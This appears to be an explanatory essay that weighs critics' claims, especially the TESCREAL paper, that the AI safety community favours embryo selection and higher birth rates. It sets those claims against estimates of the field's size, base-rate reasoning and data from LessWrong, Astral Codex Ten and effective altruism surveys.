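# How representative embryo-selection and pronatalist advocacy is of the AI safety community

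## What the claim says and how it could be tested

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence through technical research, policy, funding and advocacy. Critics have tied it to genetically selecting children and raising birth rates, two causes with followers in the same parts of the technology industry. The best-known version of this criticism comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who use the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they trace to eugenics.

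Put loosely, the claim is that people in AI safety favour embryo selection and higher birth rates. A few well-sourced profiles could show that some prominent people in the field do. A survey would be needed to show that most of the field does, and grant records or mission statements would be needed to show that its organisations work towards these goals. Much of the dispute comes from treating evidence for one of these three claims as evidence for another.

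### The practices

Embryo selection is done during in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body and usually transfers one embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. Clinics have long done this to find missing or extra chromosomes, or a single-gene disease that runs in the family. A newer and more contested practice is to rank embryos by polygenic scores, which predict a trait or disease risk by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The Hastings Center's *More and “Better” Babies*, by the bioethics scholars Daphne Martschenko and Julia Brown, uses the clinical name, preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P). Companies offer it for conditions like heart disease and, more controversially, for traits like intelligence, though its accuracy is limited.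 Parents can only choose among the embryos they have, because the technique doesn't alter the genome. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of five embryos will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean score of that couple's possible embryos. The expected gain in the trait is smaller, because the score predicts it imperfectly.

Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations can inherit the change. Ordinary gene therapy alters cells in a patient's body, and the patient's descendants don't inherit the alteration. Germline editing could in principle introduce a variant that neither parent carries, which embryo selection cannot do, but it could also introduce an error that descendants inherit. Embryo selection is legally sold in the United States, while many countries forbid using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In 2018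 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the first known births from edited embryos, twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison the next year.

Pronatalism is the view that birth rates are too low and that society should raise them. In most rich countries women now have fewer than 2.1 children each on average, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself without immigration. The usual remedies are cash, parental leave and cheaper childcare, none of which involves genetics. Martschenko and Brown describe pronatalism more narrowly, as a movement that wants as many children as possible, "but not just any kind of children", and that has become "firmly coupled" with a eugenics driven by consumer demand instead of state coercion. This description has some support when applied to the technology founders and investors in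 their essay, but using it to define pronatalism assumes the link to eugenics that needs to be shown. They themselves mention pronatalists who campaign for free childcare.

A person can hold any one of these positions without holding the others. A couple with a family history of schizophrenia may select an embryo, have one child and believe the world has enough people. A Catholic pronatalist may want large families but oppose all IVF because clinics discard embryos. A reader commenting on the Hastings essay raises the same difficulty for right-wing supporters of PGT-P who believe that life begins at conception. A doctor may recommend selection but reject germline editing as unsafe. Someone else may want research on editing for human intelligence amplification (raising human cognitive ability by biological or technical means) and have no opinion about birth rates.

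A remark in favour of embryo screening is not evidence of pronatalism. Some people do hold both views. Simone and Malcolm Collins, for example, campaign for more births and have used PGT-P themselves. But how often the two views occur together has to be measured in each group.

### Who belongs to the AI safety community

The name "AI safety" does little to settle who belongs to the community, and a broad reading of it includes the community's own critics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple account that counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. They argue that this account fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field. It would also count Gebru as a safety researcher, because she has spent years documenting harms from existing systems. Journalists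 can be just as inclusive. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the debate's factions written for the American broadcaster NPR, ran with portraits of Gebru and the political strategist Steve Bannon beside Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

In the narrower sense, the AI safety community consists of people who work, for pay or in organised groups, to reduce severe harms from advanced AI. Its core is the people who do this full time: researchers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, staff of government testing bodies, policy analysts and campaigners. Even this core is mixed. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) represented safety research with a list that runs from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also started the website LessWrong, to the UK AI Security Institute,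 Google Research and Meta. The opinions of staff at the Berkeley nonprofit are very weak evidence of what engineers at Meta privately think.

Besides its workers, the field depends on funders and forums. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Another large one is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Researchers post and debate their work on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. A small group of perhaps 30 to 60 professional grantmakers worldwide gives out hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

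The field has drawn many of its people from two even wider movements. Effective altruism (EA) tries to do the most good with given resources, and its followers also work on global poverty and animal welfare. The Rationalists are the community around LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. They share an interest in clear reasoning, among other things, and only some of them work on AI. Estimates of the size of these movements are guesswork. A commenter under the 2022 post *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* estimated that there were up to about 10,000 engaged effective altruists, with perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 of them focused on the long-term future or on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or potential.

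These circles overlap only partly, since a civil servant who tests models in London may never have read LessWrong. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless argued in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that overlapping communities have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They traced it through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The summary of their study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) stresses close-knit networks, shared jargon and the danger of a monoculture. If they are right, what happens in one circle is some evidence about the others, but it is weak evidence about their views on embryo selection. People who argue about AI in the same way can still disagree about reproduction, and none of the practices that Ahmed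 and colleagues analysed concerns it.

### How many people

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. A 2025 count put the number at 1,100 full-time workers, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* suggests that this may be too low, because the count covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, and compares this with the 3,000 to 4,000 employed by the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity.

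The 2025 count has errors in both directions. It includes 15 people each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study the present social effects of AI and would fall outside many definitions of the field. It also includes only about a hundred people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives a higher rough estimate, writing that the people at AI companies who work on making the technology safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred.

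No comparable recount had appeared by the spring of 2026. The field has certainly grown, since its training fellowships were on course to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 alone, although not all of them will stay. The best available estimate of its size is therefore a range, from 1,100 to a few thousand. That uncertainty carries over to any estimate of the percentage of "the AI safety community" that advocates embryo selection or higher birth rates.

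### Five degrees of involvement

A person or organisation can be connected to a practice to different degrees. Five are worth distinguishing, with embryo selection as the example.

| Degree | Example | Where evidence might come from |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerating it | A researcher thinks that parents should be free to screen embryos | Surveys |
| Using it privately | A couple chooses an embryo by its polygenic score | Parents' own disclosure; clinics keep records confidential |
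| Arguing for it in public | A blogger urges readers to screen their embryos | Essays, talks, interviews |
| Funding it | A donor pays for research, or an investor buys shares in a testing company | Grant lists, company announcements |
| Making it an organisation's aim | A nonprofit exists to advance the technology | Mission statements, budgets |

Tolerating embryo screening is weak evidence that someone uses it, because people tolerate many things they would never do, and most people who approve of screening will never go through IVF. Using it is also weak evidence of advocating it, since parents who screened against a disease in the family may consider the matter private.

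Many people will argue for things they would not fund, because an essay takes an afternoon while a grant uses up money that could have gone elsewhere. Funding can also mislead about aims. A donor may support an organisation for its AI research and have no interest in its other projects, and one small grant from a large fund shows what the fund permits, which may be far from its main purpose. Investors can back a testing company simply because they expect it to make money.

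Inference in the other direction is safer but can still fail. If a nonprofit exists to advance embryo selection, somebody must be paying for it, and most of its staff probably approve, though some, such as a bookkeeper, may not care either way.

Critics and defenders both conclude more than their evidence supports. A poll in which many effective altruists find embryo screening acceptable supports the first row of the table, but a critic may cite it as evidence for the last row, a movement to breed better humans. A defender who points out that a safety organisation's mission statement never mentions embryos hasn't shown what its staff think, do at home or write on their blogs. Advocacy is also easier to find than indifference, because advocacy and grants leave records, and people with no view on polygenic scores rarely write about them.

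### Two shares and a baseline

Even with the degree fixed, "how many AI safety people are advocates?" and "how many advocates are AI safety people?" have different answers. An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that the field has 2,000 workers, of whom 40 argue in public for embryo selection. Suppose also that the press quotes 80 advocates of embryo selection in all, and that those 40 safety workers are among them. Then

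- the share of safety workers who are advocates is 40 / 2,000 = 2%;
- the share of quoted advocates who are safety workers is 40 / 80 = 50%.

Both percentages describe the same 40 people. A reporter who has interviewed all 80 advocates will have found that half of them work in AI safety, and may well conclude that the two causes go together. A safety researcher in an office of fifty would expect to find one advocate there, and may find the reporter's article absurd. Both are right about the people they met. The percentages differ by a factor of 25 because there are 2,000 safety workers and only 80 advocates.

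The percentages also change if either total changes. The same 40 advocates make up 3.6% of a field of 1,100 and 1.3% of a field of 3,000. The 80 includes only advocates whom journalists quote. If 1,000 people argue publicly for embryo selection, including fertility doctors and company staff whom technology reporters don't call, then safety workers make up 4% of advocates, and the impression of a joint movement came largely from whom the press called.

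A headcount can miss differences in influence. If one of the 40 controlled a fifth of the field's money, the headcount would still come to 2%. This is a serious limitation in a field with a few dozen grantmakers, where one foundation probably supplies more than half of the philanthropic funding. Testing the claim therefore also requires separate measures of money and leadership, which a survey of ordinary staff cannot provide.

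Neither percentage shows whether advocates are over-represented in AI safety. Testing that also requires the rate of advocacy in a comparison group. To continue the invented example, if 2% of safety workers and 0.1% of all adults argue publicly for embryo selection, safety workers do so at twenty times the general rate. Advocates would then be heavily over-represented in AI safety but still a small minority of the people working in it.

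The choice of comparison group can reverse the conclusion. AI safety workers are disproportionately young, well educated and technical, and many live around San Francisco, where companies market embryo testing to people like them. If 2% of the region's software engineers argued for embryo selection too, working on AI safety would explain none of the excess. This matters for reading Martschenko and Brown, who criticize a technology elite and never mention AI safety. The comparison also has to match the degree of support. A survey showing that most Rationalists would tolerate embryo screening should be compared with the public's answer to the same question, not with the handful of people who campaign for it.

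## The TESCREAL paper and its evidence

Gebru and Torres made their case in full in *The TESCREAL bundle*, which the online journal First Monday published in April 2024. They wanted to explain why some of the world's richest companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. They discussed the AI safety community because it shares donors, founders and ideas with those companies, but describing that community was not their aim.

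### The argument

Gebru and Torres argue in the paper that nobody can properly test AGI for safety. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against the job it has to do, but AGI has no defined job, and its proponents disagree about what it is. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while two early writers on the subject, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, imagined a program with its own worries and feelings. Gebru and Torres then ask why so few people in AI question the goal of building AGI, and look for the answer in the beliefs of those who set it.

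Gebru and Torres begin their history with eugenics, the project of improving the human population by controlling who has children. They divide it into two waves, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Its followers encouraged "fit" people to have children and tried to stop the "unfit", in California by forced sterilisation from 1909 to 1979. The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation. Its supporters say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first wave, but Gebru and Torres doubt this.

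Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres trace the other six ideologies to transhumanism through shared ideas and members. For each of the six, the table gives the main evidence that Globaia reports from the paper.

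| Ideology | Central idea | Evidence offered for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman" | Huxley's presidency of the British Eugenics Society |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Messages from 1996 in which leading members ranked races by intelligence |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon overtake people and transform history | A 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lists "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity |
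| Cosmism | Posthumans and conscious machines should spread through the universe | The stated aim of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, to build "transhuman AGI" |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | A preoccupation with IQ, and approving references to Charles Murray, a writer on race and intelligence |
| Effective altruism | Do the most good with given resources | A scoring system for people, based partly on IQ, that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested |
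| Longtermism | The far future matters more than almost anything today | Bostrom's remark that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" |

Of this evidence, only Huxley's presidency ties an ideology directly to an organised eugenics movement. The messages about race and the scoring system are evidence of attitudes, which people can acquire without their ideology descending from eugenics. Bostrom's remark about massacres has nothing to do with heredity, though it may be callous. His mention of "dysgenic pressures" is more relevant, since the phrase refers to the fear that less intelligent people have more children. But he added that evolution was probably too slow for this to matter.

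According to Jaiswal, the paper names eight current or former billionaires as holding these ideologies or sharing their vision of the future: Altman of OpenAI, Andreessen, Bankman-Fried, Buterin, Moskovitz, Musk, Tallinn and Thiel. Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute in Berkeley. Musk, Thiel and Tallinn were early backers of DeepMind, whose founders approached Thiel after a 2010 conference on the coming of superhuman AI. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funds, granted $30 million to OpenAI. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, including $500 million from Bankman-Fried's companies.

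According to these records, a few donors with overlapping beliefs helped start both the leading AI companies and some of the organisations that warn about them. None of these payments went to embryo research or to a campaign for more births. Some accounts also don't clearly separate the two kinds of recipient. For example, Globaia lists a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant under xAI, Musk's AI company, although its note correctly gives the recipient as the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advised xAI.

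Gebru and Torres conclude that the pursuit of AGI continues the eugenic ideal of a superior being. They argue that this pursuit already causes harm through energy use, badly paid data work and products that nobody can test, and that talk of extinction lets companies avoid responsibility for that harm. They want researchers to build systems with defined uses instead. The strength of their argument about testing does not depend on whether AGI is connected with eugenics.

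### Origins, leaders and members

Readers have taken three claims from the paper: that the ideas behind AGI and AI safety descend from eugenics, that leading figures hold eugenic views today, and that most people in the field do. Jaiswal describes the paper's sources as writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and financial ties, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and transhumanism.

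Sources like these are appropriate for a claim about origins, which needs dated documents and a credible path of influence from one thinker to the next. That path is well documented from Huxley to the transhumanists of the 1990s, and from them to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The case that effective altruism shares these origins is weaker. Its founders began with global poverty, and their best-known philosophical influence is Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine relief. Transhumanists joined and influenced the movement, but that doesn't make it a descendant of eugenics.

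Quotations can show what a particular leader thought at a particular time. To show that leaders generally think the same, a researcher would have to list the leaders first and then check each one, including those who have said nothing quotable. The paper's eight billionaires are a poor sample for AI safety. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Buterin have all given money to the field, but Altman runs a company that much of the field worries about, and Andreessen has accused people who want to delay AI of causing deaths. The messages about race date from 1996, 28 years before the paper came out, when many of today's safety researchers were children or not yet born.

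The paper has no survey to support claims about members. Gebru and Torres concede, in a sentence quoted by Jaiswal, that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". Yet in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page presenting the paper on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they write that racism, ableism and other prejudices of the old eugenicists "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". A collection of quotations cannot show that these prejudices are widespread, because a researcher could gather the same collection from a small movement where such remarks are common or from a large one where they are rare.

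Others have gone further. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which maps the dispute between AI ethics and alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), reports that some critics traced all alignment concerns to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes the TESCREAL paper, which is about the AGI race, as a paper about the roots of "the AI safety movement". It also says that most proponents of the seven ideologies share a fantasy of building superintelligence, which is again a claim that only a count could support.

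### Embryos and birth rates

Neither Jaiswal's summary nor Globaia's profiles of the seven ideologies mention embryo selection or pronatalism, the two practices this dispute is often supposed to be about. The most closely related material is the general history of genetic enhancement and Bostrom's line about dysgenic pressures.

Torres has criticised pronatalism more directly elsewhere. Population Balance's *Highway to Hell*, an interview with Torres, covers "depopulation panic" and describes Simone and Malcolm Collins as repopulating humanity with genes they seem to think superior. Torres has also written in favour of "lower birthrates, not higher". These are objections to pronatalism itself and don't show how many AI safety workers are pronatalists.

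The strongest passage about a safety leader is in Torres's October 2025 Truthdig article, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. In it, Torres attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares call for a halt to superintelligence. Torres quotes a conversation in which Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once "transhuman children" were possible, and compared an ordinary child to a "crippled" one. Torres calls him a eugenicist for this and uses "digital eugenics" to mean the hope that posthuman minds living in computers will succeed our species.

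The quotation is good evidence that Yudkowsky doesn't object in principle to enhancing children, but he wasn't discussing the modest present-day technique of ranking embryos by polygenic scores, so it is poor evidence about that. Torres then applies the view to the whole AI safety camp, calling it "a branch of the TESCREAL movement that he largely founded". Torres bases this on Yudkowsky's remark that a transhumanist future was always the point for everyone who had been "in this for a long time". His remark is weak evidence of what his colleagues want, especially those who entered the field long after him.

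### Building AGI and stopping it

Torres distinguishes people who want to build AGI quickly from people who want to slow it down. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres describes many longtermists as "techno-cautious", because they want to be sure AGI won't destroy the future they hope for, and contrasts them with accelerationists who dismiss such fears. But Torres considers the difference shallow, and DAIR's page quotes the conclusion that the two camps' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

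Some of the best-known people asking for a halt to AI development do want superintelligence eventually. Musk signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and founded xAI a few months later. Torres also quotes a 2024 report in which Yudkowsky's institute said that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic".

For policy, however, the difference in timing matters most. Someone who wants to shut down AGI projects until a solution exists, perhaps for decades, opposes the companies that the paper was meant to explain. The companies are again the main target in *TESCREAL*, a later reference-work entry by Torres, who opens with DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and asks who founded them and why.

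Torres's own position is a counterexample to the larger claim. Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone but, unlike them, wants a permanent ban, as does the campaign group Stop AI. A person can therefore fear extinction from AI and reject transhumanism altogether. Stop AI's campaigners also belong to the AI safety community as defined earlier, so if being part of the bundle means eventually wanting superintelligence, at least some of the community is outside it.

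### Replies to the paper

One reply is that the paper commits the genetic fallacy, judging an idea by where it came from. Galton also introduced the statistical concepts of correlation and regression, but an economist who runs a regression is not practising eugenics. Whether advanced AI could escape human control depends on how AI systems work, and Huxley's presidency has no bearing on it.

This reply is correct but misses part of the argument. Gebru and Torres say both that the ideas have a bad ancestry and that the old attitudes survived and now affect which products companies build and who gets hurt. Origins can be a reason to look for such attitudes. The paper is open to criticism because it draws conclusions about how common the attitudes are from the history of the ideas and signs of the attitudes in some individuals.

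A second objection is that the concept groups together people who disagree. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, grants that it has some use, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that the descendants of humanity could spread across the stars. Outsiders may find these assumptions stranger than anything the two men argue about. But Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting all of them, when an effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

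Gebru applied the term TESCREAL loosely in 2023. *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (People of Color in Tech, 2023) reported that after the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an essay on "rogue AI", she wrote that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. She based this on the essay's topic and its citations of people like Bostrom. By that standard, the label fits almost anyone who publishes on catastrophic risk from AI, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is one of the most cited books on the subject. Used this way, the label is not evidence of a person's views on genetics.

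A critic can accept the assumptions behind the TESCREAL label without sharing its author's suspicions. Ethan Zuckerman uses the term critically in Prospect, but he believes both the doomers and the accelerationists are sincere about what they fear and hope for.

### Influence and headcount

The critics respond to the complaint about missing survey data by saying that they are writing about power. Globaia says that the paper's claim concerns the people who set the goals of the AGI race and "write its cheques", and that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies. Torres stresses in a reference entry that some of the most powerful figures in technology have embraced them. If a few people decide where the money goes, their employees' views on posthumanity may hardly matter.

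This is a strong answer as an account of how the AGI companies began. DeepMind needed early investors and found several who already believed superhuman AI was coming. A survey of its engineers ten years later would not have revealed that. The answer also defeats the common defence of AI safety that most of its staff have no interest in eugenics. Even if that is true, a field with a few dozen grantmakers could take its direction from people whose views its staff don't share.

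The argument needs more support than the critics have given it if it is to cover embryo selection and birth rates. They would have to show that influential people in AI safety, and not merely in the technology industry, favour these practices and use their position in the field to promote them. Suppose a donor provides a fifth of the field's money and privately approves of embryo selection, but would make the same grants without that opinion. Those grants give the donor a great deal of influence over AI research but none over reproduction. Grants to genetics projects from a fund that also supports AI safety would be much better evidence, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has made some.

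Influence is also harder to measure than the critics suggest, because it depends on the place and the year. Andreessen has great influence in Silicon Valley but little among safety researchers, who mostly regard him as an opponent. In 2025 Torres still described Yudkowsky's institute as "Thiel-funded", though Thiel had by then become a public critic of Yudkowsky. Anyone who weighs people by influence must also count influential people who don't hold these beliefs, because starting with a list of believers will always make believers look powerful.

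### Whom other critics name

Most writers who criticise embryo selection or pronatalism in Silicon Valley focus on executives and investors. Behrensen (2025), in *Tech Oligarchs and the Rise of Silicon Valley Pronatalism*, an article for Tech Policy Press, connects pronatalism with the political, economic and technological visions of "billionaire tech oligarchs". The Hastings Center essay by the bioethicists Martschenko and Brown focuses on much the same people. Neither criticism depends on anyone's views about AI risk. Behrensen worries mainly about concentrated wealth and power, while Martschenko and Brown worry about how an unregulated market in embryo testing will affect ideas of which children are worth having.

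The names in related articles follow the same pattern. The leading example in *Silicon Valley's tech elite want to make superbabies. They shouldn't* (Brown and Martschenko, 2024) is the Collinses, who say they select embryos for traits like IQ. *A Pronatalist Vision of Humanity's Future* (Center for Genetics and Society) calls the Collinses and Musk the most visible members of the new pronatalist movement. *Tech Titans Investing Millions to Create Genetically Engineered Babies* (Stevens, 2025) lists Altman, Thiel, the cryptocurrency executive Brian Armstrong and the Reddit founder Alexis Ohanian. None of these people works on AI safety in the narrow sense, although Altman's company employs people who do.

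Two reports connect more closely to the AI safety field. Abby Vesoulis investigated embryo-editing companies for Mother Jones in 2026, and Longreads (2026) lists the backers in her article as Thiel, Altman, Andreessen and Buterin. Buterin links the companies to AI safety because he is also among the largest donors to Yudkowsky's institute. According to the same summary, some of the investors dream of children brilliant enough to outsmart superintelligent machines. That motive comes from worry about AI, but people can worry about AI without funding embryo research.

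The other is a Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in Law in Action's *Silicon Valley Has Best Genes for Embryos*, which names the Berkeley Rationalists as a group. Stephen Hsu, a co-founder of the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, told the Journal that some of them are "committed to a long-term eugenics program" to produce smarter humans who could make AI safe. This is the most direct statement of the link in any of these articles, and it comes from someone who knows the market and has sold embryo tests. However, Hsu's phrase "some of these guys" is too vague to show how many people he meant.

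## What surveys of rationalists, effective altruists and the public show

A survey could put a number on Hsu's "some of these guys", but no published survey of AI safety workers appears to have covered embryo selection, germline editing or birth rates. The most direct survey dates from 2016, when volunteers questioned readers of LessWrong and of the blogs, forums and chat groups that had grown out of it. It included several questions about genetically modifying children. The respondents were Rationalists in a broad sense, and few of them can have worked on AI safety.

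### The 2016 LessWrong survey

The survey drew 3,083 people, about 1,620 of whom answered the questions on genetics. For each of three purposes, the organisers asked respondents whether they would modify their own child and what they thought of other people doing so.

| Purpose | Would do it ("Yes") | Positive or mostly positive about others | Negative or mostly negative about others |
|---|---|---|---|
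| Preventing an inheritable disease | 85.5% | 90.7% | 2.5% |
| Improvement | 67.8% | 74.3% | 9.1% |
| Cosmetic changes | 31.0% | 35.4% | 29.5% |

The 67.8% comes from a recount, because a software fault made the published results show zero "Yes" answers to that question. The analyst noticed the fault but could not trace it, so they went back to the database and counted 1,100 "Yes" answers out of 1,622. Of the rest, 176 people had chosen "Maybe a little", 262 had said that it depended on the strength of the improvements, and 84 had said "No". The recount included about 13 entries that the analyst had excluded elsewhere, but removing them could only move the result to between 67.6% and 68.4%.

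The wording of the question is a bigger problem than the fault. The organisers gave higher intelligence and a lower risk of schizophrenia as examples of improvement, and many people would call the second disease prevention. The 67.8% therefore probably overstates how many respondents would have modified a child just to make it more intelligent. The wording also affected opponents' answers. When asked whether they would ever consider modifying a child for any reason, 66 people said no, but only 28 still refused when the next question mentioned an inheritable disease.

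The questions were also hypothetical. Nobody had yet announced the birth of a child from an edited embryo, and the questions specified no price, risk or size of benefit. All of them concerned modification, so respondents who would choose among embryos but never alter one could not express that view.

Nearly half of the participants gave no answer on genetics. At least 36% of all participants (1,100 of 3,083) were willing to modify a child for improvement, even assuming that everyone who gave no answer would have refused. That assumption is extreme, since people usually abandon long questionnaires out of boredom.

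The number of them who worked on AI safety is unknown, but it cannot have been large. 80,000 Hours estimated that roughly 300 people worked in the field in 2022. Even if all of them had already been in it in 2016 and had answered the genetics questions, they would have given less than a fifth of the answers. Other results also suggest that the number was small. Only 18% of respondents took part in the effective altruism community, although 39% called themselves effective altruists. When asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, 17% named unfriendly AI, while 23% named an engineered pandemic and 21% named nuclear war.

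The totals can't show what the people most worried about AI thought of genetic enhancement. On the improvement question, 522 people gave an answer other than "Yes", while 314 took part in effective altruism and 271 named AI as the most likely catastrophe. So it is arithmetically possible, though very unlikely, that nobody in either of these groups said "Yes". Comparing each person's answers on AI and genetics could have settled this, but the analyst did not publish such a comparison.

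### Later surveys of the same communities

The published results of newer surveys, including one that reached alignment researchers directly, contain almost nothing on enhancement.

| Survey | Respondents | Enhancement of children | Children and birth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, 2023 | 558 | None reported | Number of children, plans for more |
| LessWrong census, 2024 | 279 | None reported | Number of children, plans for more |
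| AE Studio, 2024 | More than 100 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists | None reported | None reported |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 2,078 | Not among the announced topics | Not among the announced topics |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | 5,975 | Not in the published highlights | Not in the published highlights |

LessWrong's census is an open questionnaire that a volunteer advertises on the site and in related groups, so respondents select themselves. They also tend to be more active than other users. In 2024, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the site's front page, which the organiser thought was far higher than the share among all LessWrong users. The samples have often been small. According to *2022 Survey Results*, that year's census had 186 respondents, and 88 of them had also taken the Astral Codex Ten survey, so adding the two surveys together would count many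 people twice.

The only item on genetic modification in the published 2023 results concerns crops. The closest item to human enhancement in 2024 was a question about how much respondents would pay for five extra IQ points, and the median answer was $20,000. But the organiser wanted to test whether people price things consistently. The question was also about the respondents' own IQ, and someone who would pay to become cleverer may not want to select or edit a child.

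The next census, which stayed open until January 2026 (*2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, 2025), was unlikely to fill the gap. In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* (2025), the organiser said most of its questions came from the 2024 version and listed sixteen sections, none on genetics or reproduction.

Astral Codex Ten has much larger samples. Its author, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, collected 5,981 responses for *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) and 5,975 for *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025). His readership extends beyond Rationalists. In 2025, only 13% of respondents identified as Rationalists without qualification, and another 44% chose "sorta". The highlights he published that year covered Donald Trump, long COVID, architecture, crime and cryptocurrency, but not embryos or birth rates. He also posted the answers of about 5,500 people who had agreed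 to share them, so researchers can look for other patterns.

One of Alexander's highlights is a warning against judging a community by its most vocal members. His comment section had given him the impression that readers wanted very harsh punishments for crime, but 86% of survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. A blog's comments on embryo selection could be misleading in the same way.

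The main source on effective altruists is a survey run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The topics announced for *EA Survey 2024* were demographics, how people get involved, cause prioritisation, community information and geography, with some possible supplements. The demographic results cover gender, ethnicity, age, education, careers, politics and diet, but not parenthood or how many children people want. The researchers warn that they don't know how well their respondents represent effective altruists, because there is no list of all effective altruists to compare them with.

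In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran the survey that came closest to covering the AI safety community. It questioned alignment researchers and effective altruists through the community's own networks. The published findings cover personality, moral and political outlook, and opinions about the field's research strategy. A similar survey with two or three more questions would have measured support for embryo selection and pronatalism, at least among researchers, but it would still have left out most people who work on AI policy.

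### Children and birth rates

Pronatalism is harder to measure than support for enhancement, because surveys usually ask people about their own families. *How many babies do we want?* (John Q, 2026), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, separates three quantities: the number of children people call ideal, the number they intend or expect to have, and the number they end up having. None of the three shows whether someone is a pronatalist, because people's views on the birth rate can differ from their wishes and choices for their own families. For example, a childless person can think the birth rate is disastrously low.

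Happiness with parenthood is also a poor measure of support for pronatalism. *Bundles Of Joy* (2018), a post on Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, reported how readers felt about having had children. On a scale from 1 (very unhappy) to 5 (very happy), the 1,768 fathers averaged 4.43 and the 177 mothers 4.49. Most of these parents were glad of their decision, but the question was not about whether other people should have children.

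In the 2024 LessWrong census, 83% of respondents had no children, and only 8 of 273 had three or more. The average was 0.32 children, compared with 0.28 in 2023. YouGov's *Parents and Grandparents* (2023), a poll of 1,000 American adults, found that only 37% had never had children. Most of that difference is probably due to age, as many of the census respondents haven't had their children yet. The median respondent to the 2024 census was 31, while the median American adult in the General Social Survey, a long-running study of public attitudes, was 49.

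Plans are therefore more informative than family size. In 2024, 33% of census respondents planned to have children or more children, 39% did not, and 27% were uncertain. The 2023 figures were almost the same. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans a similar question in 2023, 47% of childless adults under 50 said they were unlikely ever to have children.

The two results are roughly comparable once parents are excluded. In the 2024 census, 107 people planned no more children and 227 had none. At most 47% of childless respondents had therefore ruled out children, and the share is lower if some of the 107 were parents who considered their families complete. But the census offered an "uncertain" option, and some people who chose it might otherwise have answered "unlikely". The data are consistent with a community about as interested in having children as other Americans, or slightly more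 so.

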